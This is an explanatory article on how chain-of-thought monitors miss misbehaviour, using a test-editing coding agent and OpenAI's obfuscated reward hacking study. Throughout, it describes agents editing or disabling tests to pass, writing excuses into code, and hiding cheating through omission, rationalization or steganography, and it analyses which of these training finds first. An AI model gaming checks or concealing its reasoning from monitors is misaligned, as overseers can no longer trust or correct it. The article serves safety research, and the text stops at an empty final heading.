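# Omission and Rationalization Compared with Steganography as Ways Reasoning Escapes Chain-of-Thought Monitors

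## What a chain-of-thought monitor reads, and how it can miss something

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes while it reasons about a task, before it gives an answer or takes an action. A CoT monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. It can catch misbehaviour only to the extent that the text reveals it. A model may leave out the incriminating step, cover it with a plausible excuse, or write it in a form that the monitor cannot read, for instance by steganography, which hides information inside innocent-looking text. Researchers disagree about which of these failures training is likely to produce first, and the answer affects which defences are worth building.

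Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one run through the network, called a forward pass. A reasoning model writes at length before it answers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so this text, called a chain of thought (CoT), can serve as working memory. Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning (RL): the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of text that led to high scores more probable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes this as a search for CoTs that make a well-rewarded answer more likely. In the simplest form of this training, the score depends only on the outcome, so optimization pressure (the push that a reward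 exerts on what a model writes or does) reaches the CoT only indirectly. The study's explanation for why CoTs are readable is that the model learned from human writing before RL began, so the most useful reasoning is likely to be in human language and about the task.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task or its checker to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Baker and colleagues compare it to a 1902 scheme in Hanoi in which the government paid residents for each rat tail they handed in, and people began to farm rats.

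A coding agent is a model that can open, change and run files. If it is rewarded when all of a program's tests pass, and one test fails because of a bug, it can fix the program or change the test so that it passes whatever the program does. Baker and colleagues trained an agent on tasks like this. They instructed it in the prompt to leave the tests alone, but it was still able to edit them. They counted a run as cheating if every test passed at the end but at least one failed once they had undone the agent's changes to the tests.

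Monitors for such an agent differ in what they read. In a separate training run with a more advanced model, an action monitor saw only the agent's commands and final output, and it caught 60% of the cases of two widespread cheats. A CoT monitor that also saw the reasoning caught 95%. For the test-editing agent, the researchers gave the monitor only the reasoning, to measure how much the text revealed by itself. Other overseers may get a provider's summary of the CoT instead of the raw text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that such a summary can drop hedges and changes of direction, and can add coherence that the original lacked.

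Before it edits the test, the agent could write any of several things:

- If its reasoning is open, the text states that the repair looks hard and that changing the test would be quicker.
- If it is silent, the text discusses the bug and breaks off, and the edit follows without a word about it. This is omission.
- If it is rationalized, the text argues that the test is out of date and ought to change, although the agent would have changed it anyway. Post-hoc rationalization is a plausible justification for a choice that the model settled on other grounds.
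- If it is benign-looking, the text narrates an honest attempt at a repair, with files to inspect and results to check, while the action that follows is the edit.
- If it is encoded, the plan to edit the test is in the text, in a form that the monitor cannot read.

### Faithfulness and legibility

A monitor always looks for something specific. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) define monitorability, following Guan and colleagues, as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The property may concern the outcome (did the agent edit the test?), the process (which steps did it take?) or an influence on the agent (why did it edit the test?).

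Baker and colleagues attribute monitoring failures to reasoning text that is either unfaithful or illegible to the monitor. A text *z* is faithful with respect to a property *v* if it contains all the information relevant to predicting *v*, that is, if *z* is a sufficient statistic for *v*. The text is legible to a given monitor if that monitor can read the information in it. For example, if a model writes out all the relevant information in French, a monitor that knows only English will still fail because it can't read the text.

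This sense of "faithful" is narrower than the usual one, which requires a text to accurately represent the process behind the answer. Baker and colleagues find the usual standard too strict, since probably only the full set of a network's internal activations could meet it, and hard to apply, since nobody has the true process to compare the text with. Their definition also doesn't require the text to cause the answer. A network could decide on an action internally, then produce both the action and an accurate account of it, and a monitor could rely on that account.

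Omission and post-hoc rationalization are failures of faithfulness in this sense, and so is benign-looking reasoning that contains no second message. No reader can recover information that the text lacks. Encoding is a failure of legibility, since the information is there for anyone who knows how to read it. What a monitor misses also depends on the property it is checking for. The agent that declares the test out of date has disclosed the edit, so a monitor will correctly report that the agent edited the test but may well be wrong about why.

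Other papers divide the subject differently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the concepts of legibility and "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists steganographic encoding as a cause of low faithfulness, alongside post-hoc rationalization, and notes that both mislead a monitor. Baker and colleagues, however, hold that an encoded text can be entirely faithful. Their appendix includes a sexist hiring decision whose real motive is steganographically encoded in a plain-language excuse.

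Suppose the agent edits the test and the monitor reports nothing. If another monitor predicts the edit from the same text, then the text was faithful and the original monitor could not read it. If every monitor anyone builds fails, we still can't tell whether the information is absent or a better monitor might find it, as Baker and colleagues concede.

A monitor can also miss something because it misjudges evidence it was able to read. The OpenAI monitor missed one cheat even though it had noticed the agent's trick for quitting the test run early. The agent had also written some correct code, and the monitor passed the whole thing. In a more systematic test, Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models grade other models' analyses of security flaws, and supplied the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 held-out analyses by one model, the jury matched the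 human annotation 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have matched it 53% of the time. A second human with the same materials agreed with the first moderately well (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.56, against about 0.15 for the jury). The sample is small, and the jury had to judge correctness rather than catch concealment. Still, missing information cannot explain the jury's failure, so a monitor's miss is poor evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

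### Load-bearing reasoning

Whether a model can leave out a step depends partly on whether the step is load-bearing, meaning that the model needs to write it down to reach its answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, test whether a whole CoT is load-bearing by comparing the probability that the model gives its answer after its own CoT with the probability that it gives the same answer when instructed not to reason. If the two probabilities are close, the CoT was not load-bearing.

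In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) define steganography more strictly, requiring the particular tokens to carry information that the model later uses. They distinguish this from vacuous text, which doesn't help the model, and from internalized reasoning, in which the model uses the extra forward passes that writing provides but the words themselves don't matter. An agent could in principle fill its CoT with irrelevant sentences while working out its edit inside the network, which for a monitor would have the same effect as omission. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated this only in heavily fine-tuned models.

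An agent can also need its CoT for the task but not for the cheat. Bürger and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a scale and apply it to a coding agent much like the one above. At the lowest level, the task and the cheat are both simple enough that the agent needs no CoT for either. At the next level, the task is harder, and the agent may need many lines to understand it and to find that it cannot solve it honestly. The cheat still takes no planning, so the decision to cheat can stay out of the text. At the level above that, the possibility of cheating biases the necessary reasoning, but no passage is devoted to it. At the highest level, the cheat is so complex that the agent has to spend a run of consecutive forward passes almost entirely on planning it.

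One hypothesis is that monitoring becomes reliable only when a task requires a long enough run of reasoning. The expected exceptions are models whose chain of thought is under direct optimization pressure, models with strong control over what they write there, and models whose reasoning is illegible. Editing a test so that it passes trivially requires little reasoning, so an agent that announces such an edit is probably doing so out of habit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to write its reasoning down from its need to, and argues that existing evaluations do not tell the two apart.

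### What counts as steganography

In the broad sense, encoded reasoning is reasoning in a form that the monitor cannot read, whether or not the text looks innocent. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, make finer distinctions. Steganographic messaging hides information that the model already has. For example, an agent that has edited a test might hide that fact in a harmless-looking report for a reader who knows the scheme. In steganographic reasoning, the model hides the computation itself. The agent works out step by step which tests to change and how, writing the intermediate results into text that appears to be about something else. Schulz and colleagues reserve "encoded reasoning" for step-by-step work in an illegible notation that isn't disguised as innocent text. A monitor may be unable to follow such text,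 but can flag it because it is illegible.

Karpov (2026) explains in *NEST* why concealed computation is harder for a model than messaging or using an open cipher. Within a single forward pass, the model has to compute an intermediate result and fit it into a coherent answer to an unrelated question. Messaging requires only the second task, and an open cipher requires only the first. Showing that a model can do one is therefore weak evidence that it can do both at once. In tests by Schulz and colleagues, models learned the separate skills far more readily than the combination.

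Skaf and colleagues use a less strict definition, calling reasoning "steganographic" if it is load-bearing and the monitor does not detect it. Their monitor was a list of forbidden strings. When penalized for using those strings, their models replaced them with substitutes and kept solving the task by the same method. Karpov, who counts reasoning as steganography only if the hiding is itself hidden, calls this ciphered reasoning. Schulz and colleagues class it as encoded reasoning in their narrow sense, which they define as illegible, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the substituted reasoning as still legible. Both descriptions can be true for different readers, since a person could follow much of what a string-matcher misses. Skaf and colleagues stress that a text which escapes one monitor may not escape a more powerful one. When a paper reports that training produced steganography,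 it therefore helps to check who or what failed to read the text.

Karpov also excludes the reasoning that appeared when OpenAI's researchers penalized visible intent to cheat, arguing that it consists of post-hoc rationalizations that contain no hidden information. That may well be right, but the experiment didn't establish it. Skaf and colleagues say only that nobody has shown that this reasoning encodes anything the model needed, and Schulz and colleagues express much the same reservation.

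### Whether the categories matter

Baker and colleagues argue that monitorability ultimately matters more than faithfulness in isolation. An agent affects the world through its outputs, researchers can label properties of outputs directly, and a bad thought that never reaches an output does no harm. Some researchers go further and regard "encoded reasoning" as a misleading category. They argue that people who look for it tend to have one particular trick in mind and are reassured when they fail to elicit it, even though the model has got past the monitor by other means, perhaps by writing less or by phrasing plain reasoning so that the monitor misjudges it. Whether text is legible also depends on who reads it, so the line between a code and a well-chosen euphemism is partly arbitrary.

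This is a sound warning about what to measure, but it is weaker as advice on what to fix, because the failures need different fixes. If the agent's plan is encoded in the text, a better reader may find it, and rewording the text before the agent continues may destroy it. Neither measure helps if the agent wrote nothing about the edit. Liu and colleagues base their diagnostic tests on this difference. Rewording the CoT should hurt the performance of a model that depends on an encoding, while removing the CoT should make little difference to a model that already had its answer.

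When the reasoning text lacks the information overseers need, they have to look at the agent's actions or the network's internal activations. For the agent that edits tests, the simplest check is to undo its changes to the tests and run them again, as Baker and colleagues did to score their runs. This check ignores the reasoning, so it works equally well whether the reasoning is open, silent, rationalized, benign-looking or encoded. But it catches only the cheat the researchers anticipated. An agent that wrote the expected answers directly into the program would pass, and the researchers warn that there may be no such check for more complex tasks.

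## The theoretical case that training finds omission before encoding

Suppose the developers of the test-editing agent start to deduct reward whenever the CoT monitor flags its reasoning. An agent that used to announce its cheating can then fix the program honestly, cheat without mentioning it, cheat while giving an excuse or a harmless account of its actions, or plan the cheat in a secret code. Which response training finds first depends on how much reward each one earns and how often the agent already produces it.

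### The reward

The simplest reward of this kind is

R = S − λF

where S is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, F is 1 if the monitor flags the text and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. If a way of behaving, or route, succeeds with probability p and the monitor flags it with probability f, it earns p − λf on average. In OpenAI's experiment, Baker and colleagues rewarded a run only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. That is almost the same as setting λ to 1, since a flagged success then earns nothing. The two rules differ only for a flagged failure, which earns −1 under the formula and 0 under OpenAI's rule.

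The reward formula has no term for whether the agent cheated or why. If silent cheating and encoded cheating succeed equally often and the monitor never flags either, they earn the same reward. The reward alone therefore gives no reason to expect omission before encoding, so the argument has to depend on how often the agent tries each one.

Developers can create a similar pressure without setting a penalty. Baker and colleagues used flagged runs to find and fix bugs in their training tasks. Each fix lowers p for the cheats that the agent announces but leaves the reward for unannounced ones unchanged, so training could gradually reinforce whatever cheats the agent happens to conceal. They had found no evidence of this when they wrote. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, rewards for the final output can also affect the reasoning, because a model trained to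 produce safe-looking outputs may learn to produce safe-looking CoTs too.

### Training strengthens what the agent already does

In reinforcement learning, "the policy can only improve on trajectories it has already sampled" (*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, 2026), meaning attempts the agent has already made. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt with the others in its group. If every attempt in the group fails, they all get the same score and the model doesn't change, a problem that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to solve. The model also doesn't change if every attempt succeeds. Once an agent earns full reward by cheating silently almost every time, training therefore gives it very little push towards more elaborate ways of hiding the cheating.

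*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model gives every token some positive probability, and therefore every finite text that the generation rules allow. But a possible text matters only if the model actually samples it. If each sample has probability s of being a rare success, the probability of at least one success in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which stays close to zero until n approaches 1/s.

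Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse this dependence on the starting model. Their "coverage coefficient" is, informally, the number of responses the starting model must produce before one earns a high reward by chance. For a simple class of models, they prove that any algorithm that works by sampling needs a lot of computation when coverage is poor, unless a strong penalty on drift keeps the target close to the starting model. They describe standard methods as passive explorers, which sample from the current model and do not seek out novelty. Active exploration can greatly reduce the number of responses that need scoring, but it does not remove the need for computation. The argument for omission therefore assumes ordinary training and is weaker when a developer deliberately rewards unusual responses.

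The text that models learn from often leaves out people's reasons. Programmers describe a change without saying why they made it, and people write up what they tried but not what they were thinking. Harmless narration is just as common. An agent trained on such text will sometimes leave out a motive even without pressure to do so, and omitting the one sentence that would state it immediately hides the motive from a monitor, whatever else the agent writes.

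A code improves the agent's reward only if earlier tokens carry information and later tokens recover it and act on it. Suppose the agent writes a usable message in a fraction *a* of its samples and reads it correctly in a fraction *b* of those. If a working code raises the reward by Δ, the average gain is *a* × *b* × Δ. Raising *a* barely increases the gain while *b* is close to zero, and the same is true of raising *b* while *a* is close to zero. As a made-up example, if *a* is one in 100,000 and *b* is one in 10,000, a working code appears in one sample in a billion.

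The weak point in this calculation is that the same network writes and reads. A network that can write in a code may well be able to read it too, so *b* could be much higher than it would be for two separate networks. However, in tests by Schulz and colleagues, models that were good at the separate parts did not readily combine them into hidden computation.

### A worked example

A simple growth rule shows how starting frequency and reward interact. Under an idealized algorithm called natural policy gradient, each training step multiplies the probability of an option by exp(learning rate × value) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives this form and notes that researchers in online learning know it as multiplicative weights. Treat each route as one option with a fixed average reward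 r, and write η (eta) for the learning rate. Then

new share = old share × exp(ηr) / Z

where Z is the rescaling factor. Since Z is the same for every route, it cancels when we compare two of them. After t steps, the ratio of silent to encoded cheating is

(silent share / encoded share at the start) × exp(ηt × (silent reward − encoded reward)).

Treating a whole route as one choice is a drastic simplification, since a real agent chooses thousands of tokens in succession. It is reasonable here because *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training with automatic checkers as close to a bandit problem (repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs) with sparse rewards and rare important events.

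The numbers in the following table are invented. The learning rate is 0.1, the penalty λ is 1, and the monitor flags all open cheating and nothing else. Silent cheating includes cheating under a harmless narrative.

| Route | Share of samples at the start | Average reward if the cheat is simple | Average reward if the cheat needs written planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | about 65% | 0 | 0 |
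| Honest repair | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Silent cheating | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Encoded cheating | one in a billion | 1 | 1 |

With the simple cheat, silent and encoded cheating earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 50 million to one throughout training. Both grow at the expense of the other routes. Silent cheating overtakes honest repair after about 45 steps and makes up 90% of the samples after 100, when encoded cheating is still below one in 50 million. Wu and colleagues prove a version of the constant ratio for rewards that are either 0 or 1. Reweighting by reward multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the proportions among the correct responses do not change.

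If the cheat needs written planning, silence costs the agent half its successes and encoding has an advantage of 0.5. The two routes reach parity when exp(0.1 × 0.5 × t) equals 50 million, so

t = ln(50,000,000) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 17.73 / 0.05 ≈ 355 steps.

The 355-step figure is less alarming than it looks, because at 1,000 samples per step, training would use only 355,000 samples. A million samples from the starting model would contain 0.001 encoded cases on average, and the developers would need about 690 million for an even chance of seeing one.

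The two results conflict because the growth rule updates every route using its true average reward, even a route the agent has never taken. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that the exact rule never eliminates an option that started with positive probability. The encoded route therefore keeps compounding from the first step. Actual training estimates rewards from samples, so an encoded route that the agent has never sampled has no estimated reward, and its advantage over silence has no effect.

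The idealized rule also favors rare routes more than the ordinary policy gradient does. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) shows that the size of an option's update under the ordinary policy gradient is proportional to the option's own probability. If the encoded route had a probability of one in a billion, it would get about a billionth of the update that the idealized rule gives it. A very large training run might sample a few encoded successes, but each would contribute very little to an average dominated by other routes.

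Many developers also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, with a weight called β (beta). Foster and colleagues use a standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. In the example, training can then raise the ratio of encoding to silent cheating by a factor of at most exp(0.5/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 150, so silent cheating remains over 300,000 times as common as encoding however long training continues. The two can become equally common only if β is below about 0.028.

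Measurements on real models support the assumption that training mostly amplifies what a model can already do, though they come from problem-solving, not concealment. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RL, often with thousands of attempts per question. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of those it solved. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. However, 10% of the questions a smaller trained model solved were new, and on a few puzzles the trained model outperformed the starting model at every sample size tested. Wu and colleagues also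 point out that RL can make a very rare solution common, provided that the solution gets rewarded.

Early success may also make the alternatives harder to find. In arithmetic tasks, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that RL made models less likely to start down alternative solution paths, with the largest single drop at the first number they chose. The models could still finish those paths when the researchers gave them the opening. If concealment works similarly, an agent that has learned to cheat silently would become less and less likely to start using a code, though it might still be able to.

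### When omission stops being cheap

Silence is worth more to the agent than openness if the successes it loses cost less than the penalties it avoids:

p(open) − p(silent) < λ × (f(open) − f(silent)).

The left side is how much the agent loses by staying silent about the cheat. This loss is close to zero for a simple edit to a test, so even a small penalty makes omission the better choice. With a penalty of 1 and a monitor that catches only open cheating, silence earns more than open cheating as long as the silent agent still succeeds sometimes. With a penalty of 0.3 and a loss of 0.5, the agent earns more by cheating openly and accepting the penalty (0.7 against 0.5). A weak penalty on a difficult cheat may therefore leave the reasoning readable.

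Leaving out the reasoning that would alarm the monitor becomes much harder when the cheat itself needs a long stretch of planning. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheats to be harder to conceal for this reason. If only the rest of the task needs a CoT, the agent can write pages about the bug and omit only the cheat, as in the coding example from Bürger and colleagues. Even when the cheat needs long planning, the plan may not be readable if the agent fills the extra forward passes with unrelated tokens.

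When silence hurts performance, the agent can rationalize instead of using a code, which can keep much of the useful reasoning in the text. For example, an agent that describes its edit as overdue maintenance can still work out in plain language which tests to change. It may be caught more often than a silent agent, but it needs no new skill. In the notation above, rationalization does slightly worse than silence on f and much better on p. Training would favour a code only if it did better than both silence and rationalization.

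Encoding also has to overcome its late start. To catch up with silent cheating within T steps under the idealized rule, it needs a reward advantage of more than

ln(silent share / encoded share at the start) / (ηT).

With the numbers in the table, that is 0.18 for a run of 1,000 steps and 1.77 for 100 steps. Any unflagged route must earn between 0 and 1, so encoding cannot catch up in 100 steps.

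The remaining possibility is that the agent stops cheating. If the monitor catches open cheating, and leaving the cheat out of the reasoning makes it fail half the time, honest repair may have the highest reward of the strategies the agent samples. In the last column of the table, its reward is 0.6, against 0.5 for silent cheating, and it starts out six times as common. After 100 steps it makes up about 94% of the samples. When encoding becomes as common as silent cheating at step 355, each accounts for only about half a percent. Under the idealized rule, encoding overtakes honest repair after about 488 steps, but in a run that never samples a code, the agent ends up doing the work.

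This outcome depends on the honest success rate. If honest repairs succeeded only 20% of the time, training would favour silent cheating even though it fails half the time. Baker and colleagues make the same point by comparing RL with rejection sampling, where the developer leaves the model unchanged and discards any output that the monitor flags. Rejection sampling keeps the unflagged good and bad behaviour in their original proportions, whereas RL can change those proportions depending on "which is easier to learn and higher reward". A monitor penalty can therefore make an agent more honest on tasks it can do but more secretive on tasks it can't.

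### Objections to the argument

**Larger models can do more without writing.** A larger network does more computation per token, so it may need to write less to perform equally well. Baker and colleagues add that models with no CoT are already fairly capable, and that researchers have trained models to answer directly in some cases that once needed a CoT. A penalty on long CoTs, which developers might add to save money, would also reward models for writing less.

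All of this raises p(silent), so a model loses less by omitting its reasoning. If scale reduced the advantage of encoding from 0.5 to 0.1, the idealized time to parity would rise from 355 steps to about 1,770. The objection is therefore a serious challenge to the hope that difficult tasks will keep reasoning readable, but it supports the claim that omission comes first. It implies that as models grow, silent cheating will spread from simple cheats to ones that smaller models had to plan in writing.

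However, hiding a computation in innocent-looking text also takes capacity. On one unusually favourable task, Schulz and colleagues found that a large model learned to do so from a reward for the final answer alone, while a smaller one stayed at chance. Larger models may therefore encode more often even though they need to less. The argument predicts omission first only if the need for a code shrinks faster than the ability to use one grows, and the growth rule doesn't determine whether it does.

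**Related skills could raise the starting frequency.** The one-in-a-billion figure assumes that the agent has never learned anything like encoded reasoning, but it might have done so in another training task or from examples of unusual reasoning. Baker and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on examples before RL could introduce CoTs that are harder to monitor, which RL could later reinforce.

This would change the outcome more than any plausible change in reward. If encoded cheating started at one in 10,000, a million samples would contain about 100 cases for training to reinforce from the beginning. With a reward advantage of 0.5, the time to parity would fall to 124 steps. But on the simple cheat, silent cheating would still be 500 times as common as encoded cheating, and equal rewards would preserve that ratio.

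So if the objection is right, models with the relevant earlier training should encode their reasoning on tasks where omitting it hurts performance, while otherwise identical models without that training should not. Experience with only the separate parts of encoding may not be enough.

A developer would have trouble ruling this out in advance. The starting frequency is the least certain number in the argument. By Wu and colleagues' calculation, finding no case in 8,192 samples shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 2,700. One in 10,000 and one in a billion are both below that limit, but they imply very different results.

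**A partial code might earn partial reward.** The sampling argument assumes that a code either works or doesn't. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a forum post, proposes that a code could instead develop gradually, without any sample having to contain a complete one. There are many ways to say the same thing, so a CoT contains arbitrary choices of wording, punctuation and order. These choices are noise at first, but by chance some come to correlate with information that helps with the task. If developers train the model on its successful CoTs, they amplify the correlation.

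Suppose that a crude code appears in one sample in 1,000 and raises the average reward by 0.05 over silence. A million samples would contain about 1,000 cases, so discovery is no longer an obstacle. Because the advantage is small, the code would take about 780 steps to reach parity with silent cheating. If each further improvement of 0.05 appeared in only one in 1,000 uses of the previous version, ten improvements would take over 13,000 steps. Under these invented numbers, a code could develop gradually but slowly, and omission would be available the whole time.

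A commenter replying to the post asks why a model would gain anything from encoding a useful fact when it could state it openly. A monitor penalty gives it a reason, because stating the fact then lowers reward, but omitting the fact avoids the penalty too. For training to reinforce a partial code, every stage of the code has to earn more reward than omission does. This again requires a task where the model needs the hidden information and where even a little of it helps. The smaller model that stayed at chance in the experiment by Schulz and colleagues did learn to compute in hidden text when they rewarded each hidden step separately. Real training often scores only the outcome, so a slightly better code would earn more reward only if it raised the success rate.

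The replies also include a dispute about where such a code would appear. The post's author expects a penalty on drift from the starting model to lead to information being encoded in choices where that model had no strong preference, such as between two synonyms. A critic replies that always choosing the same synonym is itself drift, and that grammar is much more predictable to a language model than ideas are. On this view, training would change what the text discusses before it changed the punctuation, and an attentive reader would be more likely to notice.

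The gradual account predicts that the model will come to depend on exact wording slowly during training, so replacing its reasoning with a paraphrase should do a little more damage at each checkpoint, perhaps before the text looks strange to anyone. If a model has to find a complete code by chance, paraphrasing should do no damage for a long time and then suddenly a lot. If training has found only omission, paraphrasing the remaining reasoning should do no special damage at any stage.

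## OpenAI's experiment with a penalty for visible intent to cheat

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that a coding agent cheated less often when they withheld reward for reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat. But it still cheated, and its CoT no longer revealed the cheating. They called this obfuscated reward hacking.

### Monitoring without a penalty

OpenAI started with a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, its leading reasoning models at the time. According to *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the model received a partly written code repository and had to make all its unit tests pass (a unit test is a short program that checks one part of a larger one). The model alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. The monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given a prompt describing the job, and its verdicts did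 not affect the reward.

During training, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the test run early, and the other caused tests to be skipped. Each hack spread until the researchers noticed it and fixed the bug that allowed it. The rate of hacking then fell sharply.

The researchers used these two hacks to compare monitors. The action monitor caught 60% of cheats (its recall), and 81% of the runs it flagged were cheats (its precision). The CoT monitor had a recall of 95% and a precision of 77%. So for every 100 cheats, the action monitor missed 40 and raised about 14 false alarms, while the CoT monitor missed 5 and raised about 28.

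The CoT helped so much because the agent often wrote out its plans there, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". OpenAI expects the advantage to grow as agents do more complex work, since a reviewer may be unable to find a planted bug in 10,000 lines of code but could easily notice a sentence announcing it. However, the recall figures cover only two hacks that the researchers already knew about, so they leave out any cheating that nobody noticed.

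Doubling the false alarms does little harm if a person checks each flag. It matters more if the flags determine the reward, because almost a quarter of the flagged runs involved no cheating. A penalty based on these flags would also discourage honest reasoning that looks suspicious.

### Adding the penalty

For the controlled experiment, Baker and colleagues trained two versions of the test-editing agent, a model less capable than frontier models. The baseline agent earned a reward whenever the tests passed, while the penalized agent earned one only if the tests passed and GPT-4o did not flag its reasoning. GPT-4o read only the CoT, not the edits.

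The researchers measured cheating separately by rerunning the original tests. Without this check, they might have concluded that the penalty had worked, because the monitor's flags become rare whether an agent stops cheating or learns to hide it.

The penalized agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the baseline. But it still learned to cheat, and the monitor's recall on its cheating fell to near zero.

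OpenAI published a sample of reasoning from each agent. The baseline agent writes that it can skip all the tests by adding a few lines to a configuration file, and then adds them. The penalized agent writes much more, investigating why a counter in the program goes up when the test expects it to stay at zero. It considers several explanations and settles on a plausible one. In its last line, it proposes a repair or, alternatively, a change to the test. It then replaces the test's only check with a statement that does nothing, so the test passes whatever the program does.

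*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on detecting reward hacking, calls it explicit when the CoT shows it and implicit when the CoT hides it behind a plausible but fabricated account. The penalized sample comes close to the implicit kind, although its diagnosis of the bug may have been genuine and the alternative in its last line hints at the edit.

Both agents also put an excuse in the code. The baseline agent added a message to its skipped tests blaming an unfinished component, and the penalized agent added a comment that the correct value might depend on the implementation. The baseline agent was already writing excuses for its cheating, even though it had no incentive to hide its intent there. Two samples are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that training draws on habits the model already has.

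### Penalizing compared with filtering

A recall near zero does not by itself show that training increased hidden cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 100 runs the baseline agent cheats openly in 60, cheats without being flagged in 5 and works honestly in 35. If the developer discards the 60 flagged runs, the monitor's recall on the remaining cheats is zero, because it missed all 5. Those 5 cheats make up 12.5% of the remaining 40 runs. A penalty that suppressed only open cheating, and kept the ratio of unflagged cheating to honest work the same, would produce the same figures.

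Baker and colleagues made this comparison by taking the baseline agent, rejecting any sample that the monitor flagged and sampling again, up to 32 times. For roughly the first quarter of training, the penalized agent behaved much like this filtered baseline. Then the two diverged, and filtering no longer accounted for the penalized agent's behaviour. By then the penalty was also changing the mix of behaviour among unflagged runs.

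The delayed divergence fits the growth rule in the previous section, under which hidden cheating gradually becomes more common relative to honest work wherever it succeeds more often. The match is only qualitative, and many other processes could produce the same pattern.

OpenAI advises "extreme caution" about applying such a penalty, even though it found that light pressure could make models both more capable and better behaved. Because the agent takes time to learn to hide its intent, a developer could in principle apply the penalty briefly and stop before the hiding begins, but in practice would have trouble telling when that happens. The researchers could see it only because they had an independent measure of cheating, and a developer with a reliable measure could put it in the reward instead of penalizing the CoT.

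Filtering avoids the problem but takes more computing power. If the monitor flags 60% of samples, the agent needs 2.5 attempts on average to produce an unflagged one. If it flags 90%, the average is nearly 10, and about 3% of tasks would still have no unflagged sample after 32 attempts. Filtering also does nothing about the hidden cheats that were there from the start.

### What the agent did with its reasoning

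The published text looks like omission combined with benign-looking reasoning, because the agent describes trying a repair and never states a plan to disable the test. But Baker and colleagues' design does not show whether the agent left some reasoning unwritten or wrote it in a form GPT-4o could not read, since either would bring the monitor's recall to near zero.

In *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter at first argued that the penalized agent had probably learned full steganography, because its text was far longer than the baseline's, hard to follow, and contained a strange word unrelated to programming. After rereading the text, the commenter largely withdrew the claim. Most of the text was a coherent diagnosis of a bug, and it had been hard to follow mainly because the commenter lacked the context of the program.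 The decision to change the test appeared only at the end, in a phrase too vague to trigger the monitor. The strange word still seemed odd, but it occurred only once.

Another participant had pointed out that the cheat was so simple that the model could probably carry it out without any written reasoning. This is the best reason to doubt that the agent used a code. Disabling a test required information about which test was failing and how to edit a file, and the agent could discuss both openly as part of an honest repair, so a hidden plan would have given it no advantage. The experiment therefore supports the claim that omission comes first when it is easy, but it put the agent under no pressure to find a more elaborate method.

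The commenter suggested checking whether the model's actions depended on the reasoning, and comparing how often rare words appear with and without the penalty. Either check would have helped settle the question, but both need many more samples than OpenAI published. Outsiders cannot easily produce their own samples because the original training environment is closed source, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) point out in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

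The near-zero recall was also measured with only one monitor, the same one used to set the penalty, so training could easily have favored reasoning that this monitor misses. A different reader might have noticed the brief mention of changing the test, as the forum commenter did.

The hacking would have been even easier to detect with a monitor that saw the agent's actions. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could hack in this way only because the monitor could not see what it did. An edit that removes a test's only check is hard to miss. Withholding the actions was reasonable for studying CoT supervision in isolation, but the experiment therefore did not show how well a developer's full monitoring system would work. A penalty based on actions also has risks. In experiments with a small model that wrote no CoT, Wong and colleagues found that monitors with more influence on the reward suppressed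 more hacking but were evaded more often.

### Harder cheats

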